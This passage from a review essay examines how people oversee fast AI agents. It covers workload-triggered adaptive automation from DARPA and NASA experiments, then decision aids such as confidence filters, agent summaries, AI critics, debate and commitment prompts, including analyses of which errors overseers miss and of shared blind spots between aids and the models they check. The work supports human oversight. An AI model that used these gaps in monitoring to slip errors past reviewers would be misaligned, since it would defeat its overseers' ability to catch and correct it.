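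Hybrid rules can differ greatly in how often they switch on the aid. The DARPA contractor Honeywell let any single gauge switch it on in one experiment and required two out of three in another. Suppose that each gauge wrongly indicates overload in 10% of calm moments and that the errors are independent. A rule that needs any one of five gauges would switch on the aid in 41% of calm moments, compared with about 3% for a rule that needs two out of three. Real gauges share some of their errors, so the true difference is probably smaller.

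The designer also has to define what counts as a high reading. *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (Prinzel, 1998) describes an early NASA system that reacted whenever the EEG engagement index rose or fell from one measurement to the next. It could take work away from a person whose index had risen slightly but was still very low. Prinzel and his colleagues therefore changed the rule to compare the index with each person's resting average.

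### Why a loop can switch too often

Suppose the engineer's estimated workload is 75 out of 100 when every request reaches her and 55 when the software holds some back. If the aid switches on above 70 and off below 70, it will keep switching on and off, changing her screen each time, even though neither the agents nor the engineer has changed. It comes on at 75, her workload falls to 55, the aid goes off, and her workload climbs back to 75.

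The usual remedy is two thresholds. If the aid comes on above 70 but goes off only below 50, it stays on until the work itself becomes easier. Keeping the aid on for a minimum time has a similar effect. In either case the engineer sometimes gets help she no longer needs, and she may find the system harder to predict. Morrison and colleagues saw the same problem in the DARPA systems, most of which used one signal to switch an aid on and another to switch it off.

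An aid that postpones work can also cause the next overload. The 20 agents in the earlier example send 120 requests an hour. If the software holds back half of them for ten minutes, ten requests are waiting when it switches off. The engineer would need seven and a half minutes to review them at 45 seconds each, while new requests keep arriving.

NASA's researchers at first took rapid switching in short, regular cycles as a sign that an index reflected engagement, and the engagement index produced more switches than the other indices. This is a reasonable way to choose an index, but a person working in the loop may want as few switches as possible.

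Short cycles do help with some tasks. Prinzel describes an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in which six pilots did tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks while automation switched in cycles of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The pilots tracked most accurately with the 15-second cycles. When Hadley, Prinzel and colleagues (1998) repeated the comparison with nine people, the shortest cycles again produced the best tracking, but participants rated the work as harder. Their brains also responded more weakly and later to occasional high tones, which suggests they had less attention to spare.

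These results probably don't carry over to supervising software agents. A person who picks up a joystick can see at once where the target is, but an engineer who gets a code review back after 15 seconds first has to remember what the code was for. Morrison and colleagues doubted that systems should react within seconds even in military settings, because an operator's load can rise and fall again in under a minute.

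### DARPA's four prototypes

The second phase of DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme produced the most striking numbers in the field. Its four industrial teams each tested the same people with the loop switched on and switched off. DARPA had set targets in advance, of 100% improvement for most abilities and 500% for working memory, the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind and use at once. These are the main results in the report by Morrison and colleagues:

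| Team and task | People | Aid | What improved | Gain | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell, infantry | 13 | Vibrating belt that points the way | Ambushes avoided | 380% | 100% |
| Honeywell, infantry | 13 | Message scheduler | Messages understood | 100% | 100% |
| DaimlerChrysler, driving | 5 | Delaying commands | Responses to spoken commands | 108% | 100% |
| DaimlerChrysler, driving | 5 | Switching between sound and screen | Responses to visual commands | 72% | 100% |
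| Lockheed Martin, missiles | 12 | Holding back alerts | Missiles redirected to new targets | 642% | 500% |
| Boeing, drones | 3 | Simpler map, sounds and prompts | Bombs on target | 241% | 100% |

Honeywell's participants were university students and staff who played soldiers in a simulated town. They had to find their way to an objective, avoid ambushes, fight, and keep up with radio messages. When the gauges indicated that a participant had little attention to spare, a belt with 24 vibrating elements pulsed on the side they should walk towards. A second aid repeated urgent messages more prominently and sent less important ones to a tablet computer for the participant to read later.

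DaimlerChrysler tested its system on real motorways near Stuttgart. Five of the company's test drivers each drove for two hours with the system and two hours without it, while listening to briefings, doing mental arithmetic and responding to commands. The system moved commands from one sense to the other, or delayed them when both seemed busy.

Lockheed Martin had its own employees, who were not missile experts, redirect simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight as new targets appeared. When estimated load was high, the software postponed alerts that weren't critical. The report's summary mentions 15 volunteers, but the results table and statistical test are based on 12.

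Boeing's three operators were highly trained engineers from the company and the US Air Force, each in charge of 12 simulated drones. The aid faded out the map's background, added distinctive sounds to events and marked which drones needed attention next. It came on only when the gauges showed a high mental load and the software also detected a backlog or an urgent target.

The percentages are less precise than they sound. A large percentage can come from a low starting point. For example, a person who avoids one ambush without help and four with it has improved by 300%. The report also uses its percentages inconsistently. It describes the 380% improvement as nearly four times as many ambushes avoided, but a 380% increase would be almost five times as many.

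The small samples are a more serious problem. If the aid had no effect, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three of Boeing's operators did better with it. The team reported statistical significance from six paired comparisons, so it presumably counted each person more than once. Boeing also refined its gauges and aids over a series of experiments and based its results on a subset of the data, so it could have selected favorable results without intending to.

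Morrison and colleagues call the programme "an unqualified success" and report that DaimlerChrysler met all its goals, but their tables show a 72% gain against a target of 100%, and a 103% gain in working memory against a target of 500%. A 72% improvement on a real motorway would still be valuable if it held up with more drivers.

### What the sensors added

None of these comparisons can separate the effect of the sensors from the effect of the aid. A belt that buzzes in the right direction helps people find their way regardless of what triggers it, and a prompt that marks the most urgent drone should help an operator even without electrodes. Lockheed Martin's operators may have redirected more missiles simply because alerts interrupted them less often. According to the report itself, the gains in several cases may have come from more advanced automation or a better interface.

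Honeywell did not leave its aids on all the time because, Morrison and colleagues warn, people who used them continuously would lose situation awareness and learn less about the terrain. This is plausible, since a person who follows a buzzing belt has little need to look at a map. But the experiment could not show that the trigger preserved any awareness, because the belt stayed on for the rest of the navigation task once the gauges had switched it on, and there was no comparison with a belt that was on from the start.

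To find out what a trigger contributes, researchers need to compare it with something other than no help:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Triggered aid and no aid | Whether the whole system helps |
| Triggered aid and constant aid | Whether it is worth ever switching the aid off |
| Triggered aid and the same amount at random times | Whether timing matters |
| Triggered aid and a yoked control | Whether the timing has to fit this person's state |
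| Aid triggered by a sensor and aid triggered by the length of the queue | Whether the sensor adds anything to what the computer already knows |

In a yoked control, each participant in a comparison group gets the aid at exactly the moments when a partner's signals triggered it. Both get the same amount of help and the same number of interruptions, but only the partner gets help that depends on their own state.

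The queue comparison matters most to an employer, because counting unanswered requests costs almost nothing. All four DARPA teams concluded that a working system would need information about what was happening around the user as well as brain and body signals. Boeing already used both, but its rule required them to agree, so its experiment could not show what the physiological signals contributed.

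As of the 2006 report, the programme had planned customers but no system in service. Honeywell hoped the US Army would choose its technology for the Land Warrior equipment by September 2007. Lockheed Martin was working with the Navy's cruise-missile office, Boeing with a joint programme for combat drones, and DaimlerChrysler with the Marine Corps on armoured vehicles. The Army required any gain in survival or fighting power to justify the extra size, weight, power, cost and complexity. Boeing still had to show that one operator could do the work of three, and its neural network needed retraining perhaps every few hours. A system can work in the laboratory and still fail to meet such conditions, so the lack of a deployed product is weak evidence about whether triggered help improves performance.

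### An EEG loop with yoked controls

Prinzel ran a much better controlled test with NASA's EEG system at Old Dominion University. Thirty-six students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross in the middle of a screen, and at times the computer took over this task. Throughout, the students listened to one tone a second and counted the high ones, which made up a tenth of the total.

The engagement index controlled the switching for 12 of the participants. The system updated the index every two seconds, averaged it over the last 20 seconds, and compared that average with the person's average at rest. In the negative-feedback trial, the system gave the joystick task to the participant when the index was low and to the computer when it was high. In the positive-feedback trial, the rule was reversed. Each trial lasted 16 minutes.

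Another 12 people were yoked controls, who each followed the exact schedule of a partner in the EEG group. The last 12 had about as many switches as a partner, but at random times. Negative feedback produced about 69 switches per trial, compared with 51 for positive feedback. If frequent switching were enough to improve performance, as the studies of short cycles suggest, all three groups should have performed better with negative feedback than with positive.

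Only the EEG group benefited. These are the averages over both trials, with lower numbers better in each column:

| Group | Tracking error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Own EEG | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Yoked to a partner | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random times | 10.45 | 88.5 |

The table understates the effect because it averages the useful trial, which used negative feedback, with one in which Prinzel deliberately reversed the rule to give positive feedback. If the other two groups did equally well in both of their trials, the averages imply that the EEG group's tracking error was about 5 with negative feedback and 12 with positive feedback, and that its workload rating was about 41 with negative feedback and 86 with positive.

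Two other measures gave similar results. With negative feedback, the EEG group scored 94 on the counting task, compared with 87 for its yoked partners. The EEG group's brain response to the high tones was also about twice as large (4.4 against 2.2), which usually means that the main task leaves more attention free. Participants can't easily fake this response to please an experimenter.

The result more likely reflects a benefit from well-timed switches than harm from badly timed ones in the comparison groups. The EEG group's backwards trial had the worst possible timing, yet people did not rate it as significantly more demanding than the yoked and random schedules. The amount of help doesn't explain the result either, as the computer controlled the joystick for about the same share of the time in both trials.

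It is less certain what the system was responding to when it switched between manual and automatic tracking. Under negative feedback, the index averaged about 8 while people tracked by hand and about 12 while the computer did it. Under positive feedback, these averages were roughly reversed. Much of this difference comes from the rule itself, which uses the index to decide when people track by hand. But people tracked best in periods when the index, which is supposed to measure engagement, was low. This casts some doubt on the theory that a high index shows close attention to the task.

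Alternatively, the loop may have responded to physical effort. Muscle tension can add to the beta activity in the index, so gripping the joystick for a while might have raised the index and prompted the computer to take over. Each participant would then have rested when her own arm and eyes needed it, which a partner's schedule could not provide. The experiment would still show that individual timing helps, but an inexpensive sensor in the joystick might work as well as EEG.

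Prinzel cites broader warnings about adaptive automation from Charles Billings, David Woods and Earl Wiener, all specialists in how people work with machines. Woods argued that automation often looks simple to its designers but turns out to be powerful and hard to direct, and gives users little information about what it is doing. That complaint seems to apply to a loop that reassigns the task every 14 seconds because of a signal the person cannot perceive. People in the experiment evidently coped with it, but they had only one simple task to hand back and forth, whereas a pilot who isn't sure who is flying the aircraft is in danger.

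The experiment had only twelve people per group and no conditions with constant automation or constant manual control. It also tested how well people did a task themselves rather than how well they supervised a machine doing it. Still, it is good evidence that a physiological trigger can improve performance beyond the effects of the aid and the interruptions alone.

More recent aviation research has concentrated on recognising a pilot's state. Yiu and colleagues (2025) and Hamann and Carstengerdes (2026) recorded signals in flight simulators but did not use them to change what the pilots were doing. Such work may eventually improve estimates of a pilot's state, but it doesn't show whether pilots would fly more safely if those estimates triggered help, because a more accurate estimate can still trigger an unhelpful aid.

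### Slowing the machine down

Wilson and Russell (2007), in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, tested workload-triggered help on a task closer to oversight. Operators supervised simulated uninhabited aircraft, and when their physiological signals indicated a high workload, the system halved the aircraft's speed.

Operators did significantly better when their own signals triggered the aid than when they had no aid. Aid at random times helped less, so the benefit depended partly on timing.

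Timing would matter because slowing a vehicle doubles the time the operator has to make a decision if one is approaching, but saves her no effort if she has nothing to decide.

A designer could also avoid rapid switching by leaving the aid on after the first trigger. The system would then only have to detect when the hard part begins. In many jobs the computer already has the data to do this, for example when several vehicles are about to reach their targets. A critical-event trigger might then work as well as a physiological one.

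The aid gave the operators longer to respond, but did not make them think faster or see more, so it changed the machine's side of the latency inequality. The same approach would help the engineer with 20 agents. If they worked at half speed, they would send 60 requests an hour instead of 120, and her utilisation would fall from 1.5 to 0.75. But the agents would also do half as much work for as long as the aid was on. A sensor could reduce that loss by limiting the slow periods to the times when she needs them, and this may be the best argument for having one.

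### Triggering on missed changes

Parasuraman and colleagues used performance to trigger help, so their participants needed no electrodes. Sixteen adults carried out simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions with one drone and one ground robot. They had to identify 20 possible targets from the air, each within six seconds, and decide what the robot should do each of the seven times it stopped. They also listened for their own call sign and answered questions about the situation.

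Eight times per mission, an icon on the map jumped to a new position, and participants had to press the space bar if they noticed. This measured whether they were keeping track of the map while doing other tasks. In a preliminary experiment, participants noticed 35% of the changes that happened while they were working with the aircraft, and only 13% of those that coincided with a flashing signal from the robot.

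The aid was software that identified the targets. In the static condition, it switched on for everyone halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, it switched on at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes. In the manual condition, it never switched on. These are the results for the second half of the missions:

| Measure | Manual | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
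|---|---|---|---|
| Changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The difference between the static and the adaptive aid was statistically significant for changes noticed and for workload, but not for the questions.

The paper reports the extra gain from adaptive aid as 54% in its results section and 34% in its discussion. The rise from 42.9% with static aid to 57.8% with adaptive aid is 14.9 percentage points, a relative increase of about 35%, so the discussion's figure is nearly right. The 54% seems to come from dividing the 14.9 points by 27.7, the average gain of the two aided conditions over manual work.

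A more important problem is that the adaptive and static conditions were almost identical. Each of the 16 participants flew four adaptive missions, and in 60 of those 64 missions the aid came on exactly as it would have in the static condition. When the workload was high, every participant fell below the threshold, so everyone got the aid. When the workload was low, the aid stayed off for three people in the first round and one in the second.

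The other four missions cannot account for the result. Even if the people in them had gone from noticing no changes to noticing every one, the average over 64 missions would have risen by only about 6 points, and the reported difference is 14.9. Parasuraman and colleagues also found the same pattern when they left out the participants who hadn't received the aid. The adaptive condition's advantage therefore did not come from the decision to help some people and not others.

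Chance may explain the result, although the better workload ratings and faster answers to call signs in the adaptive condition make that less plausible. Participants may also have told the conditions apart and tried harder in one of them. Neither explanation supports the conclusion that context-sensitive help is better than help at a fixed time. Supporting that conclusion would require a trigger that often provides help at different times from the schedule.

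Parasuraman and colleagues also argue, based on the easier missions, that the adaptive aid brought weaker performers up to the level of the stronger ones. The 13 people who received the aid in those missions had noticed fewer changes in the first half than the three who didn't, but the two groups did equally well in the second half. Some of this improvement would have happened without the aid, because a score based on four events depends heavily on luck, and people who have been unlucky in one half of a mission tend to do better in the next.

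The same luck limits any trigger that relies on a few mistakes. Suppose help comes when a person catches fewer than two out of four changes. Someone who notices 30% of changes on average will miss out on help about 35% of the time, and someone who notices 60% will get help she may not need about 18% of the time. An engineer who supervises reliable agents sees so few real errors that her employer would have to plant some to score her. With one planted error an hour, a score based on four would take half a working day.

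The experiment does provide good evidence for the simpler claim that relieving people of one demanding task leaves them more attention for the rest. When software took over identifying targets halfway through, people noticed almost twice as many changes and knew more about the situation. This is encouraging for oversight, since complacency is worst when other work competes with monitoring. But the researchers measured how well people noticed other events, not how well they checked the software's identifications, where complacency would be most likely to appear.

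### Giving work back

When an overseer stops checking, the system should take over her other tasks rather than the checking. If a workload sensor had prompted the system to take over more of the monitoring in the complacency experiments, the participants would have had even less reason to look at the gauges. Taking over the joystick or the fuel tanks instead would have been better, because it would have left the participants with the monitoring, the one task on which safety depended. For the engineer with 20 agents, the system could postpone her own coding and email before it cuts the number of risky commands she sees.

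Another approach is to have people do the automated task themselves from time to time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), as reported by Prinzel, found that a temporary return to manual monitoring made people miss fewer failures afterwards. This helped both pilots and non-pilots, and the benefit lasted longer when they took the task back repeatedly. Unlike a more prominent display, manual work requires the person to look at every gauge, and it may remind her how often faults occur.

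A fixed schedule can do this without a sensor. A sensor would be useful only if it improved the timing, for instance by helping the system return a task to someone who is becoming drowsy and spare someone who is already struggling. The NASA loop did something similar when it gave the joystick back to people whose index was low. But participants in that experiment were tracking a target, so the result doesn't show that they would also have caught more of an automated system's mistakes.

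Another problem with handing work back is that people often perform worse just after they return to manual control, as Prinzel notes. This matters most when the task comes back because something has gone wrong. A hospital can reduce the risk by having its pharmacist check a few complete prescriptions without the software's verdict when nothing urgent is waiting. Similarly, an engineer could do a small task from beginning to end. If she instead takes over from an agent halfway through, she has to reconstruct what it was doing before she can contribute, and if the loop takes the task away again a minute later, most of her effort is wasted.

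## Do decision aids help people catch a faster system's mistakes?

A decision aid changes what the overseer sees and needs no information about her mental state. For the engineer with 20 coding agents, it might hide harmless requests or point out a flaw in an agent's code. Such aids usually make people's answers more accurate on average. But much of the gain comes from cases where the AI was already right, and the overseer's job is to catch its mistakes.

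### Teams of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

When the AI is the better of the two and a person can accept or override each of its answers, the arithmetic is simple:

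team accuracy = AI accuracy + corrections − wrongful overrides

Each term is a share of all cases, so a team that does worse than the AI has overturned more of the AI's right answers than wrong ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teams in the meta-analysis gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. This result is discouraging for oversight of systems that are usually right.

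The same researchers now run a version that updates itself, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. But the pattern matches the earlier one, and the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

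These averages measure overall performance across many different tasks, but an overseer needs to know what share of the AI's errors people catch. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 416 people and 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Without help, groups of three people answering by vote were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78%.

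One aid showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy was 20.6% in the group with the aid and 36.7% in the group without it. On the questions Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the aid. The results were similar for a second aid, which used Google's Gemini to split questions into parts. Where Gemini was wrong, accuracy was 21.8% with the aid and 36.2% without it. With either aid, people also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans.

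Shi and colleagues did not assign people to these conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The three-answer aid still had a weakness when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right. In a set of questions about lying, people in that situation picked the right answer only 11% of the time when they chose from the list, even though the answers were in random order and the software hid which one Sonnet preferred.

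### Filtering and ranking

A filter removes cases from the overseer's queue, and a ranking reorders the queue. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report by Vectra AI to show why computer-security teams need such help. The teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said that 83% were false. The paper proposes a system for submarines, not yet tested, that would choose alerts by their risk and by how busy the operator is likely to be. It would estimate the operator's workload from the vessel's depth, nearby contacts and recent manoeuvres, without a sensor on the operator.

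In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a filter that used people's answers only where an AI fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker searched the web and rated sentences written by Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. Over 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for majority votes among people. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

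Such a filter would spare people 85% of the work. But going by the percentages, the 280 sentences contained about 111 of the fact-checker's 236 wrong ratings, or 47%. The fact-checker was confident in the other 125 or so, so the filter would not have sent them to a person.

Confidence-based filters have done less well on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined people's answers with GPT-5-mini's in this way and raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone.

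The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's reported confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is useful, but not enough to find most of the errors without also sending people many correct answers to check.

Overseers can also choose what to check. In Faas and colleagues' grading exercise, participants preferred this to checking everything. Some sensibly looked for borderline cases or mistakes the AI seemed likely to make. Others concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which probably don't contain the worst errors.

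### How many errors must an aid flag?

An aid can also flag suspicious cases and leave the rest in view. People then look harder at the flagged cases and, being prone to complacency, less hard at the others. Suppose that an engineer catches 50% of errors without help. With the aid, she catches 90% of the errors it flags and 10% of those it doesn't. If the aid flags a share a of all errors, she catches

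0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

This is more than 50% only if a is more than one half.

| Share of errors flagged | Errors caught with the aid | Change from 50% unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | −16 points |
| 47% | 48% | −2 points |
| 50% | 50% | none |
| 70% | 66% | +16 points |
| 90% | 82% | +32 points |

An aid that flagged 47% of errors, the share DeepMind's filter would have sent to people, would leave her slightly worse off. She might not notice, because she would see the errors she caught thanks to the flags but not the ones she had stopped catching.

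The three catch rates are only assumptions. If she catches a share u of errors unaided, f of flagged errors and m of unflagged errors, the aid helps when

a > (u − m) / (f − m)

If something keeps her checking the unflagged cases, so that m is 30%, the aid has to flag only a third of the errors. If the software hides those cases, m is zero and the aid has to flag 56% of the errors.

Whether an aid helps also depends on her workload. Suppose 20 agents send 120 requests an hour and she has time to review only 80. If she catches half the errors in those 80, she catches 33% overall. An aid that lets her review the whole queue then helps if it flags more than 29% of errors. The same aid can therefore help an overloaded reviewer but harm a careful one who has enough time.

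The formula counts all errors equally, so an aid that flags nine in ten formatting mistakes but misses most destructive commands would score well on *a* and still make the engineer's oversight worse.

### Summaries of agent activity

Summaries give the overseer less to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on an agent that uses a web browser to carry out tasks. In the first, people used the agent's existing log, which included short summaries of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

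The second study compared three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so the ranking is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable, which may explain the ranking, since a flowchart can show a sensible plan and leave out where the agent read the wrong price.

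The third study used a checklist linked to the full log. Each participant judged four answers with this new interface and four with the ordinary log, and half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% (37 of 48 judgements) with the new interface and 73% (35 of 48) with the ordinary log. The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra right judgements came from people accepting correct answers.

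People took an average of 221 seconds per answer with the checklist and 233 without it. With the checklist, they found errors about 40 seconds sooner, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 without it).

A study with 24 wrong answers per interface could easily miss a modest benefit. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference. The summaries also had a flaw that real products are likely to share. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

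Better displays can save more time than this. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people using an interface for following long-running agents took 90 seconds to answer a question about what an agent had done, compared with 145 seconds on an ordinary dashboard. Shortening the engineer's 45-second reviews by the same percentage would be just enough for her to keep up with 20 agents. But the participants were told what to look for, and an overseer often doesn't know.

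A model's visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how it reached its answer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Explanations and evidence

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an explanation for an AI's answer are useful to the overseer. They ran ten versions of their fact-checking task, each with a different group of about 72 people, and compared results on the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker had been unsure.

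People who saw the system's reasoning and verdict were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences it had rated correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. They did significantly worse than people without help on the sentences it had rated wrongly, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Only one version helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. It showed people the search results and the quotations the fact-checker had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Accuracy rose to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% for people without help. When the researchers combined majority votes from people who had this evidence with the fact-checker's confident ratings, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the votes came from unaided people.

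A likely reason is that people have to work out what a quotation implies, whereas they can adopt a verdict without doing so. The fact-checker could also find the right page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, a mistake that a person reading the same page might not make.

The benefit did not last into a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. An engineer who reviews agents every day is more like the practised raters than the beginners, so an employer should test an aid on experienced staff before relying on it.

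Another approach is to help people compare possible answers. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people who were reporting illegal online content and had to pick the law it broke. Some received a conventional explanation of the AI's choice, while others received "evaluative" assistance, which sets out evidence for and against the options. When the AI was wrong, people with evaluative assistance were 28 percentage points more likely to pick the right legal provision than people with conventional explanations. This is a large difference between two kinds of help, but it doesn't show that either is better than none.

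These results can be consistent with the updated meta-analysis, even though it found that people gained more from AI when its answers came with explanations. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to accept more of its answers will raise their average accuracy, even if people catch fewer of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

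### AI critics

A critic is a second AI that looks for faults in the work of the first. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that critics OpenAI trained to review code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The people therefore helped mainly by rejecting false criticisms and seem to have found few bugs that the critic had missed.

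Filtering out false reports is useful because a team that gets too many will stop reading them. But this is a narrower job than oversight usually implies, and it may shrink as critics improve.

Two AIs can also argue for opposite answers while a person judges. In DeepMind's experiments, this removed the over-reliance that a single explanation caused, but people were no more accurate than without help. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reported a somewhat better result with 192 people. Each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own answer, questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

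The researchers chose the questions so that the model alone was right on three of every four. People who had read both arguments ended up at 73% accuracy, and the others at 69%. Overall, the arguments made no significant difference to how much people improved. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

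If this result holds up, arguments for both sides make people less inclined to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. That is a bad tradeoff on a quiz, where all mistakes count equally. It could be a good one for an engineer reviewing commands, because wrongly stopping a safe command wastes a minute, while approving a dangerous one can destroy a database. But participants took about seven minutes per question, so nobody could use this method on every request from 20 agents.

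### Deciding before seeing the advice

People can struggle to judge a case independently once they have seen a recommendation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Their accuracy was around 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when they were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

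A commitment prompt makes the reviewer record her own view before the software reveals the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which such prompts reduced over-reliance, but they don't fully prevent it. All of Recchia's participants gave their own answer first, yet the probability they assigned to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81% after they talked to the model. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though by less. Since everyone committed first, the experiment can't show how much further they would have moved without committing.

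Experts may hold their first view more firmly. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts rated teaching videos, then saw AI ratings in which the researchers had planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught large errors more often, objecting to 55% of errors of four points but only 29% of errors of two points. They rarely changed their own ratings. Even when the AI was right, they moved towards its rating in only 16% of cases, although they presumably already agreed with it in some of the others.

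An overseer who commits to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is harder for it to mislead, but also harder for it to correct. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how good her judgment is without the AI. An experienced pharmacist who records a dose before seeing the software's recommendation has a sound answer to compare it with, but a novice may have only a guess.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's also takes time. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before it shows them the AI's, then displays the two side by side. Because the reviewer does the full evaluation and then a comparison, the AI may improve her answer but cannot save her time. An engineer who is already falling behind could do this for a few high-stakes changes, or for a random sample, but not for every command.

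### When the aid makes the same mistakes

An aid is most valuable when it catches errors that both the supervised system and the overseer would miss. If the aid and the system use the same model, or models with similar training, they may miss the same errors.

Suppose that the engineer's agents make 100 errors. Thirty come from a blind spot that the aid shares, so it flags none of them. It flags 80% of the other 70. Overall, the aid flags 56% of errors, which is enough to help according to the formula above. With the same catch rates as before, the results are:

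| | Other errors (70) | Shared blind spot (30) | All errors (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught without the aid | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Caught with the aid | 52 | 3 | 55 |

With the aid, the engineer catches five more errors in total, but only 3 of the shared errors instead of 15. The organisation most needs a person to catch the shared errors, because no software in the process will find them. If more than 37.5% of errors were shared, she would catch fewer errors overall with the aid than without it.

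Models seem to share more errors with one another than with people. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between whether one member of a pair answered a question correctly and whether the other did. It was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, and 0.41 for people and a model. Someone who always chose the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with at least 78.1% when choosing between a person's answer and either model's.

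People's errors overlapped more with the model's when they had an aid. This matters because if a person's main advantage is that she makes different mistakes from the model, an aid that leads her to make the same mistakes removes the main reason to include her.

Tests of a decision aid can overstate how many errors it catches. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Anthropic's Claude reviewed code by a model of its own family and found all five textbook bugs every time. When the bugs depended on more obscure knowledge of a field, four models from three families found anywhere from none to all of them. Each experiment used only five functions, but the results show that an employer who tested an AI reviewer on familiar bugs could measure a catch rate close to 100% and then find it much lower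 on the errors that agents actually make.

A critic from another company should help somewhat, though the correlation between Sonnet and Gemini suggests that its errors won't be independent of those of the system it checks. Ordinary software can be more independent. For example, a program that checks whether a command touches the live database doesn't share a language model's blind spots, although it can detect only what its programmer anticipated.

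### Who supervises the aid?

One argument against relying on AI assistance is that it only moves the problem of oversight and never solves it. An engineer who relies on an AI critic to tell her which commands deserve attention is supervising the critic. If the critic can be wrong, she needs a reason to trust it, and if she adds a second critic to check the first, she needs a reason to trust that one too.

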